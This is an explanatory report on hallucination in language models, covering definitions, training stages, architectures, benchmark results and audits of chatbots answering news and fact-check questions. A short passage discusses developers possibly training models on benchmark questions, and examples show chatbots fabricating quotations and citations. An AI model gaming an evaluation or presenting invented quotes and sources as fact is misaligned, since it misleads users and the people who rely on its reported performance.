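# Hallucination in Current Language Models: Does It Persist Across Architectures and Training Methods?

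## What counts as a hallucination and how language models are built

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Much of what they produce is accurate, but they also state falsehoods just as fluently, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a small example. On 11 November 2025 they put the question "What does PGGB stand for?" to three popular chatbots. ChatGPT, running the model GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came back with a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began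 with "Of course!" and settled on "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of these is right. The Production Guild of Great Britain does use those initials, and any of the three systems could also have replied that it didn't know. (Claude's fund does not even fit the letters.)

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses nearly the same definition, "plausible but false statements", but leaves out unsupported ones. Gibberish doesn't count because it isn't plausible, and neither does a short story, because it isn't presented as fact. A model that says "I don't know" instead of guessing isn't hallucinating either. Declining to answer in this way is called abstention, and it matters a good deal for how researchers count errors.

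Research papers often use the term more loosely than this. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed from these papers, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported doing so in their own work. The loose usage also affects detection. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, the detectors flagged hedged answers and refusals more often than confident errors. A detector can therefore appear to work well while missing the answers most likely to mislead someone.

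"Hallucination" remains the usual term, but some researchers prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for "bullshit" because they consider the models indifferent to truth.

Kim and colleagues define "confabulation" in a narrower, testable way. They ask a model the same question in many different wordings, under several settings. If at least one version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. The labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases, though one more wording might still produce the right answer and turn a confabulation into an illusion. The PGGB example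 shows only one answer per chatbot, so we can't tell which kind of error each made.

### True to the world, true to the source

Whether a statement is a hallucination also depends on what it should agree with. A hallucination can fail on factuality, which is agreement with the world, or on faithfulness, which is agreement with a text the model was given, such as an article to summarise. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) bases its taxonomy on this distinction.

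An output can contradict its source and still be true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. The paper concludes that any test has to specify what it treats as the truth, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

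Some of the confusion comes from changes in how the term has been used. Liu and colleagues recount that machine translation researchers first used it for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. The term came to cover falsehoods about the world in general only as models became able to answer questions without a document.

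A summary can also be faithful to its source and still be false, if the source is wrong. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated answer above its search results, cited an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, treats this as a hallucination, and it fits the definition because the system presented a falsehood as fact. But the system had repeated the claim from a page, whereas "Perfect Guard Group Buy" looks like the model's own invention. A better filter on sources would have prevented the bee error, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models would invent facts even after training on text with no errors in it.

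Shao defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the intent behind it. On that view, the bee and guard group examples both became misinformation when they reached people. A false answer that a developer catches in testing is not misinformation, because it never gets that far. A true sentence that a model wrongly adds to a summary is unfaithful, but it is not misinformation either.

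### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers make these systems in stages, and each stage is a place where hallucination might start, or where it might be reduced.

Pretraining comes first. The developer collects text from across the internet and cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives high probability to each token in the corpus given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

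p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Training lowers the average of −log p over the corpus, a quantity that does not depend on whether the text is true. OpenAI points out that the corpus has no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language. Training on it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", the model may well supply a date even if the corpus never mentioned his birthday.

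Everything after that is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation follows, using pairs of better and worse answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the target as a curated answer in SFT and a ranking in preference optimisation. An older form of preference optimisation, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer and then uses its scores as a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and learns directly from the pairs. Neither a curated answer nor a ranking guarantees that the preferred text is true, because that depends on who wrote or ranked it and what they checked.

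Developers also train many recent models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check. This works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. RLVR is important for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such pipeline from end to end. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released the data and the intermediate versions as well as the finished models. The base models learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then from another 100 billion that concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering, and then from long documents. For the larger model, this took about 47 days on a cluster that grew to 1,024 specialised chips. Post-training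 (SFT, then DPO, then RLVR) took about nine days. The developers mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training. A modern base model may therefore have seen a fair amount of assistant-like text before post-training begins, which complicates any comparison of models before and after post-training.

The order of the stages varies too. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the earlier OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO and ended with a further alignment stage. Olmo 3 has an experimental line, RL-Zero, that skips SFT and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Variants like these let researchers change the training while keeping the starting point fixed.

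Finally, the developer builds the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model, such as GPT-5, from the system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, filters and web access. With web search, which is optional, the model can use the pages it finds as well as what its parameters store, but it has to stay faithful to those pages, and some of them are wrong. An error by ChatGPT is therefore not necessarily evidence about GPT-5 on its own.

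### Architectures, and what nearly all of them share

Architecture means the layout of the network, not how the developer trains it. The most common design is the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets each token use information from all earlier tokens.

A mixture of experts is a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It is more a variation on the transformer than an alternative to it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of fact sheets by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka.

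Recurrent and state-space models, such as Mamba, differ more from the standard design. They compress earlier text into a state of fixed size, which saves memory on long texts but loses direct access to each earlier token. Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill in many tokens over repeated passes, instead of writing strictly from left to right. Raschka explains in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that most diffusion models are still transformers inside. LLaDA, for example, uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 3.

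Language models without self-attention are rare. Of the 138 model cards that Raschka counts in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, only xLSTM 7B has none. Hybrids are more common, making up over a fifth of the collection: 23 cards combine attention with linear-attention layers, which work much like recurrent ones, and 8 more combine it with Mamba-style layers. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, 69 of 93 layers use linear attention. Because each card counts once, developers that release many versions weigh more heavily. The count also doesn't establish how the leading closed models are built, since their developers publish little about their designs, though Raschka did place GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 among the transformers in late 2025. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, he remarks on how similar recent models still are in structure to GPT-2, from 2019.

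Nearly all current language models first learn by predicting text from a huge corpus, much of it from the internet, and use attention in at least some layers. The versions available to the public have also gone through post-training. If every chatbot on the market hallucinates, the cause could be any of these shared features, and looking at more chatbots won't identify which one. Finding the cause requires experiments that change one feature and hold the rest constant, or a theoretical argument that covers a whole class of models.

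### Every model, equally often, or the same inventions?

"Does hallucination persist across architectures and training methods?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether hallucination occurs in every kind of model that answers a useful range of questions. The restriction is needed because a program that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates.

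Another question is whether hallucination occurs equally often across models. This is hard to compare because the "hallucination rate" in a headline could be any of three percentages. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 20. Its wrong answers make up 20% of all the questions, 25% of the 80 it attempted, and 50% of the 40 it did not get right.

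The choice can reverse a ranking. The table compares this imaginary model with two real ones, using OpenAI's published results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
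| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The imaginary model beats gpt-5-thinking-mini on the first two measures and loses on the last, which is how often a model guesses rather than abstains when it doesn't answer correctly. Someone choosing a reference tool might care more about the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Accuracy alone is also a poor guide, since the two real models are two percentage points apart on right answers, yet o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. Long answers are harder to evaluate because one paragraph can hold a dozen claims, and the evaluator has to decide how to separate them.

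It also matters whether different models invent the same things. Equal error rates don't show this, since two models can each be wrong on a fifth of the questions without ever giving the same wrong answer. In the PGGB case, three chatbots gave three different expansions, so anyone who had asked two of them would have noticed that something was wrong. If that pattern is typical, asking a second model is an easy way to check the first, but agreement between models is much weaker evidence if those trained on similar text often produce the same falsehood.

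## Benchmark results for current closed and open models

The newest models still hallucinate, and how often depends heavily on the task. On a set of hard factual questions in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got about 12% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got about 2% wrong, but it answered fewer questions correctly. Earlier that year, when researchers asked models for long answers with sources, no model had an average hallucination rate below 30%.

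### Short questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of hard factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Models answer without web search or other tools, so the test measures what they know and what they do when they don't know the answer.

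In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, added new questions, and fixed ambiguous ones. Most models score lower on the new set because of these changes alone, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

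A grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Two of the published measures matter most here:

net score = % correct − % incorrect

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

Because correct answers don't count towards this rate, a model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on the rest scores 100%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). These figures imply a hallucination rate of about 57%, measured as wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% were wrong, out of the 21% that weren't right. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI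 has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives similar rates for OpenAI's latest models, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have a rate of 4%, the lowest on the page. One news report, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026), called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Another, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), said that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time. That number matches Artificial Analysis's own page, but the description is wrong because 4.2% is a share of only the questions that Carbon did not get right.

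Carbon's wrong answers make up an even smaller share of all questions. Voss reports that Carbon answered at least 45% correctly. Three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places, so Carbon's net score can't be above 64, and its accuracy can't be above about 66%. Carbon therefore failed to answer between 34% and 55% of the questions correctly, and 4.2% of those failures were wrong answers. That is roughly 40 to 70 wrong answers out of 3,000 questions, compared with about 360 for Fable 5.2.

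| Model (reasoning effort) | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of those not right | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | at most 77% | 59% | at least 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 45–66% | 4% | about 2% |

The ranges in the table are inferences from the published scores and rankings. They are wide but still show the trade-off. Fable 5.2 gives many more right answers than Carbon, but also many more wrong ones. The net score weights right and wrong answers equally, and Fable 5.2 scores higher on it. If a wrong answer counted four times as much as a right one, Carbon would score higher even if its accuracy were only 45%.

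A model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model becomes more useful and no less truthful. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 answers 12 wrongly and abstains or answers only partly on 9, which gives it a rate of 57%. If it learned the answers to 3 of those 9 and nothing else changed, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but there would be only 18 questions it didn't get right, so its rate would rise to 67%. Such differences in knowledge may explain part of the gap between models on this measure, but they can't explain a gap as large as the one between 4% and 57%.

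The available figures for xAI and the Chinese developers come from the original version of the test, so they are comparable only with each other. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post from June, quotes rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. Chinese models have both the highest and the lowest of these five rates. Voss cites the Stanford AI Index, which used the same benchmark and found a rate of about 22% for xAI's Grok 4.2, the best of the 25 models it compared.

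A developer's reputation for caution may not last from one generation of models to the next. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, at the benchmark's launch, Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and that the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times that of Claude Haiku 4.5. A year later, Google has the lowest rate, and Anthropic's best model gives a wrong answer on more than half of the questions it fails to get right. The two years' percentages are not directly comparable, but a change of questions alone is unlikely to explain Google's move from heavy guessing to the lowest rate.

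### Long answers with sources

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in conversations with follow-up questions. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. One programming question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a way for computers in a cluster to pass information to each other. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-ups. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

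For law, medicine and research, an automatic judge splits each answer into claims and samples up to five. For each one, it searches for the cited source, reads the full text if it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model claimed that the SimpleQA benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge and cited a real paper on the benchmark, but that paper requires answers that don't change over time.

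Code needs a different method because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same answer. The judge therefore checks the whole response for made-up packages, imports and function calls. The response fails if it contains even one.

| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
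| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 67.7% | 90.9% | 90.7% | 59.2% | 77.1% |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 70.0% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 61.8% | 80.1% |

The first three columns give the share of checked claims that failed, and the code column gives the share of whole responses that failed. The average mixes the two, so it is fine for a rough ranking but is not a failure rate for either claims or responses.

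These failure rates are also much higher than the rate of false statements would be, because a true claim with the wrong citation fails and a model without search has to cite from memory. Opus 4.5's 84% failure rate on research claims doesn't mean that 84% of them are false. But the citations usually don't support what the model wrote, and they make its claims look better supported than they are.

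Web search mostly fixed the problem of nonexistent sources. On research questions, it reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. It helped less with the content of the claims, as cited sources still failed to support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's. Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. They also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers. Part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

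Search did not reduce hallucination in every case. In code, it halved GPT-5.2-thinking's rate but Opus 4.5's rose by 3 points. In law, Opus 4.5's rate fell by almost 12 points and GPT-5.2-thinking's rose by 2. The two increases are not good evidence that search does harm, because differences that small could easily be chance with 600 responses per setting in code and up to 1,500 claims in law. The results do show that a developer can't assume search will help one model just because it helped another on the same task.

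Errors also become more common as a conversation goes on, at least when models have to cite sources. Each new answer draws on the whole conversation, including the model's earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later, which suggests that models build on their own errors. Follow-up questions may also concern more obscure details than the opening ones, which would raise the error rate too. In coding conversations, errors become less common, probably because the requests narrow from building something to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

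Reasoning had uneven effects on hallucination rates. In law, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium, and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every level. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning versions were within one percentage point of each other on average. With more reasoning, models also tended to make more claims and cite more distinct sources, which gave them more opportunities to make errors.

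### Why the same model can look careful and careless

In November 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures). GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, had more than three times that rate. On HalluHard, Haiku 4.5 does worse than GPT-5-thinking at its default effort, with an average hallucination rate of 79.5% compared with 64.8%.

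Much of this is probably because the two benchmarks treat declining to answer differently. On AA-Omniscience, every "I don't know" that replaces a wrong answer improves the score. On HalluHard, the judge checks only the claims a model makes, and the questions call for detailed answers. Recognising a question it can't answer helps a model little in a long explanation, where it has to decide sentence by sentence what to leave out. Haiku 4.5 seems good at declining short questions, but much worse at writing long answers that its sources support.

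Hallucination rates also depend on the kind of fact a question asks about. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about research papers and artworks, some invented by the researchers and others real but little known, using the same question templates for both. Models tended to decline the questions about invented items and give wrong answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that an invented title is absent from the training data, whereas an obscure real one appears just enough for the model to recognise it and try an answer. A benchmark that consists mostly of fake entities will therefore make a model look more careful than one about obscure real things.

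*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an example of this half-knowledge, in which a model has learned enough about a subject to attempt an answer but too little to answer correctly. Since 2023, Li and a few colleagues have asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o had learned that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real titles from the 2023 contest.

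Rates are much lower on well-documented subjects. In its tests of GPT-5, OpenAI compared long answers from seven of its models without web access. The models hallucinated 0.8% to 5.9% of their factual claims on LongFact-Concepts, which asks about well-known concepts, and 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore, which asks for biographies. With web access, the five reasoning models in that group had rates of at most 5.7% on every test. HalluHard reports far higher rates for GPT-5 because it uses obscure material and a judge that checks citations in full. Fan and colleagues designed it partly because scores on the older tests had little room left to improve.

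Summarising a supplied text is even easier. Voss reports hallucination rates between 3.3% and 7% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Mistral model on Vectara's summarisation leaderboard. That test measures only faithfulness to the source text, so it doesn't show whether a model would invent facts without a document to work from.

### What size changes

Larger models store more facts. Li's benchmark measures this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. For some of the harder ones, a model must give the year an institution was founded. For others, it must give a little-known computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work. A model can't work out these answers from other facts it has stored. Even if it can narrow a university's founding to between 1500 and 2025, about 500 years remain possible, so storing the exact year takes about 9 bits.

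Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² of 0.91). Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, so learning the last rare facts would require much larger models. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), which makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts.

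The way Li filtered the questions may make the relationship look tighter than it is. He dropped a question as ambiguous if a stronger reference model got it wrong and a weaker one got it right. Some of these questions were presumably ambiguous, but on others the weaker model may have known more.

The limit still seems to apply to newer models. Among 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no clear sign that recent ones know more rare facts than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. So if a new small model hallucinates less on obscure facts, it has probably learned to decline more often, or it has access to search. LFM3-1.7B, which has only about 1.7 billion parameters, fits this explanation. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1 is 8%, third behind the two Gemini models. A model that small can't know most of the answers,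 so a rate this low means that it declines to answer most of the questions.

Li's score can't show how often models hallucinate, because it counts both refusals and wrong answers as failures. He warns that a strict refusal policy can hide tens of percentage points of a model's knowledge.

On HalluHard, larger models within a family hallucinated less. The rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus show the same pattern, at 79.5%, 65.6% and 60.0%, although Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes. Most of the improvement in the GPT-5 family came in law and code. On medical guidelines, GPT-5 still hallucinated 92.8% of the time, compared with 95.3% for nano, which suggests that the extra capacity did little to improve recall of what a particular guideline recommends.

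Model size is a poor predictor of hallucination rates across model families. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-5.2, and its hallucination rate on the original AA-Omniscience is more than three times as high. The two models come from different companies and their training also differs, so the comparison can't show that bigger models hallucinate more, although the blog that made it draws that conclusion. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark, it found that larger models were more accurate but not always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. Size seems to determine much of what a model knows, but developers can apparently, without changing its size, make a large difference to how it responds when it doesn't know the answer.

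### Hard questions, automatic graders and private training

None of these rates applies directly to everyday use. Artificial Analysis removes questions once they become too easy, so the remaining set is deliberately difficult for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people would find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task. Most of the errors were in visual perception, so the error rate isn't a hallucination rate. The drop does show that single attempts can substantially overstate reliability, and models answer each AA-Omniscience question only once.

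Automatic grading errors matter most for the lowest rates. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% corresponds to at most about 70 wrong answers in 3,000. If the grader misjudged just 1% of all the answers, it would make 30 mistakes. If those all went the same way, they would raise or lower a count of 70 by more than 40%. Answer keys also contain errors, and Fan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3% for SimpleQA. If AA-Omniscience has a similar error rate, some of Carbon's supposed hallucinations would be correct answers. The difference between 4% and 8% would then mean little, though the difference between 4% and 57% would still be meaningful.

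HalluHard's judge is a version of GPT-5-mini, so an OpenAI model is grading models from OpenAI and its competitors. Fan and colleagues checked it against two postgraduates who reviewed about 120 claims from ten answers. The judge agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the reference was right, and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on support, so the judge isn't far behind a human. But all ten answers came from the research questions, so the check doesn't cover medicine or law, and it's too small to reveal a modest bias towards one developer.

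A developer could also train a model on the benchmark's questions. When Artificial Analysis compared net scores on the published and private questions of version 1.1 across 86 models, the average difference was only 0.2 points. This is reassuring about the models tested in October, but the company had only just replaced the published questions, so developers had had little time to train on them. Even without seeing the questions, developers have a reason to optimize for the benchmark, since accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's overall index and the hallucination rate another 5%.

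Optimising for a benchmark would not necessarily be cheating. If Google taught Gemini 4 to decline to answer when it is unsure, that would be an improvement for its users. But readers can't tell from a score how the developer achieved it. Carbon's 4% could come from training on examples of admitting ignorance, from a reward that penalises wrong guesses, or from a filter outside the model.

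## False claims from chatbots in everyday use

Chatbots still give people false information in ordinary use, even though most can now search the web. Journalists who checked 2,709 answers to news questions in 2025 found a significant problem in 45%. By October 2026, a public database listed 2,184 court cases in which someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations.

These figures combine errors with different causes. A chatbot can invent a claim, copy it from a bad source, or misreport a good one. A wrong answer from a product with search may come from a page it has just retrieved, which isn't the case on AA-Omniscience. Testers usually see only the answer, not how the system arrived at it.

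### Questions about the news

The 45% figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audiences, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added its own opinions.

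An answer counts towards the 45% if it has a significant issue on any of these criteria, so that figure is not a hallucination rate. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers. These included answers that cited no source and answers with claims that the cited page didn't support. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others, mainly because of its sourcing. The four products had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, at 18% to 22%.

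In one published example, Perplexity was asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike and made up quotations from their union and the city council. In another, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. In a third, Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

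The cause of other errors is less clear. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope more than a month after he died, though Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. The error could have come from old training data or an old web page. The journalists' ratings don't separate errors by cause, so the study can't show how often the chatbots invented things. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotes, 12% had significant errors in them, but even this figure combines made-up quotes with altered and misattributed ones.

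The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the second. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a difference that small could be chance. The BBC had also used paid versions of some products in the first round and free ones in the second.

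There is no sign yet that the study has been repeated in 2026. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The BBC's tests in that study used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old.

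### The same questions every day

A more recent project, the AI Trust Benchmark from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, puts the same questions to chatbots every day. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks of answers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. For this first round, Full Fact's staff checked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, while others concerned disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

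The models did fairly well, answering many of the questions accurately and reliably. None repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. Their most serious errors were presenting old policies or figures as current and giving rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a handful of clear cases of inconsistency, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

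A chatbot's answer to the same question can change from one day to the next because chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, a search may return different pages, or the company may have updated the product. Daily testing reveals the change but not its cause. It also shows that the result of asking a question only once depends partly on chance, since two testers a day apart could report opposite results for the same product.

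The errors Full Fact found are also difficult to sort by cause. A chatbot that applies an English rule to Scotland has probably misread or overgeneralised a source rather than made something up, because the rule does exist. An outdated benefit rate could come from an old page or from the model's memory.

### False claims already in circulation

Chatbots did worse when asked about hoaxes. In a test from August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about fake images and false claims, both before and after publishing its own fact checks. Multiple models gave false answers at both stages, so publishing a correction was not enough to prevent the errors. Some answers cited fake news articles as evidence, so those errors were copied from their sources. Some answers given after the fact checks were correct, but Grok also made a new mistake.

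*A benchmark for AI to build trust*, by the charity Full Fact, reports "dozens of major errors" in this test, but that count isn't an error rate. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its API, the interface programmers use to reach a model, rather than ChatGPT itself. The objection is reasonable if the question is what ChatGPT's users see, but the answers were still false, and many other companies build their products on the API.

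NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run a similar test for longer. Its staff choose false claims that are spreading online and ask chatbots about them in three styles, one of which assumes the claim is true. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading tools repeated the false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later.

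Part of that increase came from chatbots answering more prompts. They declined 31% of NewsGuard's prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the share with a false claim rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase. If every response either repeated the false claim, rejected it or declined to answer, the share of all responses that rejected it also rose, from about 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the worse results to chatbots answering more prompts and having web access, and adds that both changes made them more useful for some prompts.

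The rate has since fallen from 35% to just over 28% for 11 products, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). That audit used only ten false claims, so a single convincing one could move the overall rate by several percentage points, and the drop may reflect easier claims as much as better chatbots. The latest audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), also used ten claims and covered the same 11 products, but NewsGuard's announcement of it doesn't include an overall rate.

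Results for individual products are even less certain. The August 2025 rates in Euronews (2025) range from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 57% for Inflection's Pi. These percentages are consistent with a test of 30 answers per product, or ten claims each presented in three styles. Claude would then have repeated a false claim three times, Gemini five times and Pi 17 times. The difference between Claude and Gemini is too small to rank them, but Pi did clearly worse than both.

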